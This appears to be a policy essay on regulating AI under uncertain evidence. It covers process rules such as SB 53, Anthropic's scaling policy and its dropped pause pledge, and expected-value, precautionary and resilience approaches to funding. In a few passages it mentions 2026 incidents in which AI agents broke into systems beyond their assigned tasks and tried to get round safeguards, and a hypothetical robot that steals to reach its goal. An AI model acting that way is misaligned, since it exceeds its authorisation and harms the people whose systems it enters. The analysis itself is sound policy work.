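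Governments had good reason to act on climate change before they could count most of the damage. But they had more evidence than AI regulators have, because scientists could measure carbon dioxide every year and had a physical theory of how it warms the planet. The climate case shows that forecasts can justify action when a tested theory supports them. It gives much less support for acting on a forecast of AI catastrophe that rests mainly on expert judgement.

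Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. Companies have an interest in asking for more evidence even when a danger is imaginary. If they ask for delay in nearly every case, their requests are little help in judging whether a danger is real. To learn more from history, researchers would need a list of past warnings that includes false alarms.

The comparison better supports an argument for disclosure. Tobacco and oil companies knew more about their products than the public did, as AI developers do now. Bommasani and colleagues use the same history to argue for independent checks on companies' claims, though they don't suggest that AI companies have the same motives. Several AI companies have published warnings about their own models, which tobacco companies failed to do with their products.

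For AI agents, the early internet may be a better comparison than either industry. By the 1970s, researchers were warning that computer systems were insecure. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers dealt with individual incidents and missed the chance to fix the underlying design. The 2026 break-ins were similar in that the damage was limited and not part of the assigned task. But the internet also brought huge benefits, and Bommasani and colleagues don't estimate how much strict early security rules would have delayed them.

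### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will help to improve the evidence.

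They propose 15 such rules, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. The United States had adopted only one in full, a government institute to study AI risks.

The case for process rules depends on what they cost and what they achieve. If expected harm is the only consideration, a rule is worth having when the probability of the harm is greater than

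p = C / (r × L)

where C is the cost of the rule, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and r is the share of that loss the rule would prevent on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. A restriction that costs $2 billion and prevents 30% of the loss is worthwhile if the probability is above 6.7%. A reporting rule that costs $20 million and prevents 1% of the loss is worthwhile above 2%. But if officials hardly use the reports, and the rule prevents only 0.1% of the loss, the probability has to be above 20%. A cheap rule needs less proof only if somebody acts on what it reveals.

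New York City's hiring law is almost purely a process rule, yet few employers had posted an audit when researchers looked. SB 53 could have similar trouble. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but the text of the law partly supports its argument, because it doesn't require an outside auditor to check a company's claims. The public will see only anonymised summaries of the incident reports, starting in 2027.

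Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents can help an opponent in court. Casper and colleagues' partial answer is to require every developer to document its risks. Courts could then compare developers' records, and a careless company would look worse than a thorough one. This might work for a few large AI developers that courts and journalists watch closely, but it worked poorly for New York employers, who could avoid producing a damaging document by deciding that the audit law did not apply to them.

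Companies may also fear that disclosure will lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers to act, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. The reply is fair but incomplete, because lawmakers can also misread a frightening test result, and a company that publishes more than its competitors may attract more of the blame.

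By mid-2025, Casper's group and Bommasani's both wanted more disclosure, independent testing and incident reporting. SB 53 includes some of each, though it leaves independent testing up to the companies. The two groups still differ over how readily to treat a lack of evidence as a reason for restraint. Neither fully explains what a legislature should do if it passes the process rules, waits several years and still can't tell whether the risk is large.

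### Do governments act first on harms they can measure?

Newsom's decisions in 2024 suggest that it is easier to pass laws on known risks. According to his veto message, he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the 30 days before he rejected SB 1047. But opponents of regulation also say there is no evidence for some of those risks. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who said there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". Lofgren thought the evidence of discrimination was ample. The pymetrics study later gave her some support, but only because the researchers had obtained a company's private records.

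The dates on which rules took effect, or are due to, don't show a consistent preference for measurable harms.

| Rule | Main type of harm | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring audits | Measurable | Disclose | Enforced from July 2023 |
| EU, banned practices such as social scoring | Mostly present-day | Stop the practice | February 2025 |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Large-scale or catastrophic | Assess and reduce risks | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
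| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic | Disclose | January 2026 |
| Illinois, AI in employment | Measurable | Avoid discrimination | January 2026 |
| Colorado, algorithmic discrimination | Measurable | Take reasonable care | Postponed in 2025 from February to June 2026 |
| New York State, RAISE Act | Catastrophic | Disclose | January 2027 |
| EU, high-risk uses such as hiring | Measurable | Control risks, test and document | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

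In the EU, officials gained powers over general-purpose models more than a year before employers and software vendors will have to meet the duties for hiring tools. Colorado passed its discrimination law in 2024, before any state passed a law on the most advanced models, but lawmakers chose to postpone it in 2025, whatever they have done with it since. In mid-2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues, legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that would make frontier developers publish safety protocols and undergo annual audits. New York's bill became the RAISE Act.

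Governments have acted on some measurable harms. The National Law Review reports that the amendment postponing the EU's duties for high-risk AI also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. These harms have identifiable victims and few defenders, and banning them doesn't require every employer in Europe to set up a compliance system.

Cost may therefore explain more than measurability does. A discrimination law can affect thousands of employers, banks and software vendors, while SB 53 places its main duties on a handful of large companies that were already doing much of what it requires. The type of duty also seems to matter. The Colorado law and the EU's high-risk duties, which lawmakers postponed, and SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, all required businesses to control risks as well as disclose them. The pattern is loose, since the EU's rules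 for general-purpose models and the Illinois employment law also require more than disclosure, and both went ahead.

Missing standards are another explanation, and they affect both kinds of harm. Lofgren objected to SB 1047 because developers had no agreed way to test for critical harm. The European Commission justified the delay to the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. Even a harm that is easy to count can be hard to regulate, because an employer needs to know which data to test, how often, and what result is good enough. Providers of general-purpose models could use a code of practice while they waited for formal standards.

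Lobbying is harder to separate from cost, because businesses lobby most against the rules that would cost them most. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. We can't tell from Newsom's message how much the opposition influenced him. The EU may provide a better test. If the technical standards are ready before December 2027 and legislators postpone the hiring duties again, cost or lobbying will be a more likely explanation than missing standards.

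## Rules for dividing money and attention between risks

Disclosure rules cost governments little, but programmes that reduce harm directly can be expensive. A government or charitable funder that can't pay for all of them has to choose, usually before anyone has settled how likely a catastrophe is.

Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on one of two programmes, each of which costs the full amount. (The numbers here are invented.) Programme A tests hiring and credit software and is certain to avert $30 million of measured harm. Programme B works on containing AI agents and makes a $1 trillion catastrophe 1% less likely, so a probability of 10% would fall to 9.9%. Well-informed people put the probability of the catastrophe without the programme anywhere between 0.01% and 10%.

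### Expected harm

The standard rule is to choose the programme that averts more expected harm. For A this is $30 million. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, then

value of B = p × 1% × $1 trillion = p × $10 billion

B is therefore worth $1 million if p is 0.01% and $1 billion if p is 10%. It beats A whenever p is above 0.3%.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The same is true in the example, where B would beat A at any probability above 0.03% if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion.

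The funder still needs a single figure for p, and the range alone doesn't supply one.

| How the funder spreads belief over the range | Average probability | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Every value equally likely | 5% | About $500 million |
| Each factor of ten equally likely | 1.4% | About $145 million |
| 98% chance that p is 0.01%, 2% chance that it is 10% | 0.21% | About $21 million |

Three funders could read the same studies, each hold a different one of these three sets of beliefs, and disagree about whether to fund B without any of them making an arithmetic mistake.

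The rule also seems to let anyone win an argument about funding by describing a bigger disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. His reply addresses the probability of disaster but not how much programme B would reduce it. At the low end of the range, B lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, which no experiment could distinguish from no effect.

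B might do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as in size. Suppose B has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1% and a 40% chance of raising it by 1%. B then lowers the risk by only 0.2% on average, so p has to be above 1.5% for B to beat A.

### Precaution

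A precautionary rule gives extra weight to catastrophic or irreversible harm. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on extinction probabilities, Tokson (2024) points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact figures. He recommends "maximin", or choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe.

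Taken literally, maximin favours programme A. B makes the catastrophe only slightly less likely, so in the worst case it happens whichever programme the funder chose. Choosing A would still have averted $30 million of other harm. The rule favours B only if the funder applies it to the probabilities, by assuming that p is 10%, the most pessimistic estimate. The result then depends entirely on that estimate. If another forecaster said 50%, B's value would rise fivefold, even without new evidence.

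Comparing regrets is a little less extreme. Choosing B over A wastes $29 million if the low figure is right, while choosing A over B forgoes $970 million if the high figure is right. A funder who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would choose B, though this answer also depends on the ends of the range.

The case for precaution is stronger when a harm can't be undone, as with deaths, because a government can later repeal a restriction that proves unnecessary. But precaution can also cause harm that is hard to reverse. Patients may die while they wait for a drug that AI would have helped to find. A licensing scheme for powerful models may entrench the few companies that already hold licences. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if developers make models useless for finding software flaws, defenders lose a tool while determined attackers train their own models.

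Tokson accepts that the lost benefits of AI might outweigh its harms. But a regulator would have to compare two uncertain quantities to find out, and maximin was meant to make that comparison unnecessary.

He also thinks experts can estimate the chance of extinction by breaking it into parts that have precedents. For the last part, in which a more capable species displaces a weaker one, he cites humans' effect on other species, whose extinction rate has risen to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. That range spans a factor of ten, and it leaves out the uncertainty about whether an AI system would behave like an invasive species.

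### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They recommend resilience, meaning action taken in advance to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Their examples, which they call "no regret" policies, include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

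Suppose the funder finds a programme C of this kind, such as better monitoring for infectious disease. It averts $25 million of harm from ordinary outbreaks and makes the $1 trillion catastrophe, in this case a pandemic, 0.5% less likely:

value of C = $25 million + p × $5 billion

C is the best of the three programmes if p is between 0.1% and 0.5%. Outside that range it is never a disaster, but the label "no regret" is too generous, because compared with the best choice, C costs the funder $4.5 million if p is 0.01% and $475 million if p is 10%. C also looks good here partly because the invented figures make it nearly as useful as A against everyday harm, which may not be true of real programmes.

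Resilience helps most when a society can recover from the first failure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that societies usually can, because organisations try out a system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The break-ins of 2026 partly tested this idea. OpenAI paused training and added safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face, but it had missed or failed to act on earlier warning signs.

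### Splitting the budget

The table shows the value of each choice, including an equal split between A and B, in millions of dollars. The middle column uses the beliefs from the last row of the earlier table.

| | p is 0.01% | 98% chance of 0.01%, 2% chance of 10% | p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 21 | 1,000 |
| Half to A, half to B | 15.5 | 25.5 | 515 |
| C | 25.5 | 35.5 | 525 |

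If half the money buys half the effect, splitting it between A and B averts an amount of expected harm between what each would avert with the full sum. The funder would therefore do better to put everything into whichever averts more.

Splitting the money makes sense if the first dollars spent on a programme do more good than the last. Suppose the first $5 million spent on A averts $22 million of harm, because the team starts with the worst software, and the next $5 million averts only $8 million. If the first half of B's budget produces 70% of the full budget's effect, an equal split averts about $37 million under the beliefs in the middle column, more than spending everything on A or on B. The funder should keep moving money until the last dollar does equal good in both programmes.

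This is a better reason for splitting than wanting to treat categories fairly, because equal shares depend on how many categories there are. A funder who splits money equally between "present" and "catastrophic" harms would cut each share from a half to a third after adding a category for slow harms, even though the risks haven't changed.

### When is it worth finding out?

Before choosing, the funder could pay for a study of whether p is really 0.01% or 10%. Suppose it starts with a 2% chance that the high figure is right, and has only A and B to choose from. Without a study it should choose A and avert $30 million. If it could learn the truth first, it would switch to B in the 2% of cases where that is better:

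0.02 × $1,000 million + 0.98 × $30 million = $49.4 million

Learning the truth is therefore worth $19.4 million, nearly twice the funder's budget, even though the study would probably confirm that A was the right choice.

| Chance that the high figure is right | Better programme without a study | Value of learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | A | $1 million |
| 2% | A | $19 million |
| 2.9% | Either | $28 million |
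| 20% | B | $23 million |
| 90% | B | $3 million |

Information is worth most to a funder who can't decide between the programmes, and little to one who is nearly certain. It is worth nothing if no possible result would change the decision. If a study could only move the 2% to 1.5% or 2.5%, the funder would choose A either way, even if the science were excellent.

Real studies make mistakes, so suppose one detects a high risk 80% of the time when it exists and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't. After an alarm, the chance that the high figure is right rises from 2% to about 14%, which is enough to justify B. Even with these errors, the study is worth about $12.7 million. By comparison, when forecasters learned the result of Active Site's biology trial, their median estimate of a major outbreak caused by humans fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

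Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. They compare catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 a roughly 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. But astronomers already knew which measurements they needed. Nobody knows this for AI, so a funder should expect research to give imperfect answers at best.

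A study can also come too late. Suppose both programmes lose 20% of their value with each year of waiting, because harm continues and AI systems become harder to change. Waiting one year for a free and perfectly accurate study gives an expected value of $39.5 million, still more than the $30 million from funding A immediately. The expected value falls to $31.6 million after two years and $25.3 million after three. Even a study this good is worse than no study if it takes longer than about two years and three months. A funder with a new budget every year can avoid most of this loss by paying for A now and using the study to decide next year's grants.

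The result may also describe models that are already out of date, as Active Site's did. Anthropic (2026) gives this as one reason its evidence on biological weapons remains ambiguous.

### Commitments that depend on a threshold

The funder could make an "if-then" plan instead of waiting, paying for A now and promising to switch to B if an agreed study puts p above 0.3%. But the promise is worth little if nobody can tell whether the threshold has been reached, or if the funder can abandon it once keeping it becomes expensive.

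Both problems arose at Anthropic, which in September 2023 became the first AI company to publish a policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed to applying stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It also promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards could keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

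Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous requests because of the policy, and it began using them in May 2025. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen because it was so hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests aren't good enough to show that it is high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

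It can also be hard to tell whether a numerical threshold has been met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which can be met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of that automation. METR estimates a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate rests on a slightly different comparison, but because the interval includes 2, nobody could be sure from these figures whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

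In their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add that a company has a reason not to declare that it has reached a threshold if the declaration would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. New York's employers had a similar reason to decide that the hiring law didn't apply to them.

### The pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise that implied a pause. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company argues that if a careful developer stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

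This is a real problem, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023. The company also acknowledges in its July 2026 policy that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before anyone could see whether keeping it would cause the damage the company feared.

The promise had always been weaker than many people thought. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second allowed it to do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. They still prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise that the company would have escaped when it mattered. They also note that the withdrawal did not lower any safeguards already in place.

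The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has promised to follow some of the industry recommendations if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters. This is good evidence that a non-binding goal can get work done, but much weaker evidence about what the company would do if a goal required it to delay a profitable model. Anthropic also set the goal and judged the result itself.

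Such a delay came anyway in November, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and put off the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the six-week delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. In his essay on the decision, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it.

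So a company can slow down without waiting for its competitors, at least briefly. But no threshold triggered this delay, and nobody outside the company could have predicted it or held the company to it. Most of the industry's other pauses in 2026 followed incidents. Thresholds have led to safeguards and restricted releases, as with GPT-6 Astra, more often than they have stopped development.

A regulator could solve much of the competitive problem by applying one threshold to every developer. Anthropic itself, in its July policy, favours having outside bodies judge safety arguments from all the leading companies. California's SB 53, however, lets each developer choose and revise its own thresholds.

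### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The two kinds of risk compete for money, and some critics think they also compete for attention. In a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", *Nature*'s editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

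The record since then is mixed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose after news of its November delay, so investors don't necessarily punish a company for worrying about its own product. But one day's share price can move for many reasons. And Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which is odd if talk of catastrophe protects them from regulation.

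Price replies to *Nature* that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that good regulation has to deal with both. He also thinks the burden of proof is heavier for those who dismiss a catastrophic risk, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about one. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers privately put the rate at about 1 in 100. Price thinks *Nature* dismissed leading AI scientists without having the expertise to do so.

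Price makes a good case against refusing to discuss catastrophic risk, but a low bar for taking a risk seriously doesn't justify a low bar for paying to reduce it. He suggests a crude upper limit for an acceptable risk to humanity: the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million flights. It isn't clear what corresponds to a flight in AI. If it is a year, or the release of a model, almost every estimate in the dispute is far above the limit, so the limit doesn't help in choosing between programmes.

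Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether such narratives are a distraction. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

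The headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The effects on immediate harms were smaller and less consistent. "Adjusted P" in the table allows for the number of hypotheses tested, and values below 0.05 usually count as significant.

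| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First, 3,000 people | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third, 4,800 people | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second, 3,000 people | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

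Only the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment supports the charge. That fall narrowly missed significance and didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would have looked significant by chance without the adjustment. In all groups, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The control group read nothing, so reading anything about AI might have caused some of the changes.

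The experiments can't show how headlines affect budgets, because participants could rate both kinds of harm highly without making the trade-offs that a fixed budget requires. The participants were also members of the public who had just read a few headlines, not officials or foundation staff who had been reading them for years. In a closer test, people who award grants would read one set of headlines or the other, then divide a fixed sum between the two kinds of harm.

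Some groups that campaign on AI have concluded that warnings about extinction are not a good way to draw attention to that risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for such groups, find that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise public concern about AI, while messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. If they are right, talking about present harms may be the better way to win public support for regulating either kind of risk, though that support may not extend to a law on engineered viruses.

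There is little data on grants. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after many news stories that spring about AI causing human extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works mainly on present harms, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work largely on present harms.

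These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding. They can't rule out distraction, because nobody knows what the foundations would have given if the headlines had been different. A few grants also don't show how government money or researchers' time moved. Competition is easier to see where places are limited. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four round-table discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness.

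### Measures that serve both, and measures that conflict

A funder can avoid some of this competition by choosing measures that help with both kinds of risk. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. One person might want limits on AI surveillance to protect workers from intrusive employers, and another to prevent a future dictator from using it to stay in power forever. They can support the same law without agreeing on which danger is greater.

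Stix and Maas also suggest cooperation on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. They warn that a divided field loses influence, as nanotechnology researchers did after a public quarrel in 2003. By contrast, scientists who agreed on specific goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Several measures from earlier cases also fit this description:

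- Compulsory incident reports that include near misses and the amount of use would help to measure both chatbot harms and agents' attempts to get round safeguards.
- Legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers would help to expose a suppressed hiring audit as well as a suppressed safety test.
- Records of what automated systems did, and on whose instructions, would help a rejected applicant and an investigator of a break-in.
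- Better disease monitoring would help against natural outbreaks and against engineered ones.

Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, and that people may agree only on a vague principle such as "responsible AI". Different risks can also require different details within the same policy. An incident form for hiring software must record the applicants' race and sex, while one for AI agents must include a log of their actions. An agency that can afford only one kind of specialist will be good at handling only one of these kinds of incident.

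In other cases the two aims conflict. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Open models reduce the power of a few large companies and let outsiders study bias, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to help with weapons. Licences and export controls have the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between these approaches is unlikely to work. They favour openness for now, but ask governments to be ready to change course.

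Monitoring and disclosure cause similar conflicts. A company that searches its users' conversations for signs of a planned attack may catch someone dangerous, but it also builds a surveillance system that a government could demand to use. Publishing the details of a break-in helps the public judge the company but may also help the next attacker.

Agreeing to disagree doesn't settle such choices, because a developer either releases a model's files or keeps them. Whoever decides has to return to the disputed probabilities and consider which mistake would be easier to correct. A company can release a closed model later, but it can't take back one it has already released. That favours caution about any single release, but it is a much weaker argument for a permanent ban, which could concentrate power in a way that is just as hard to undo.
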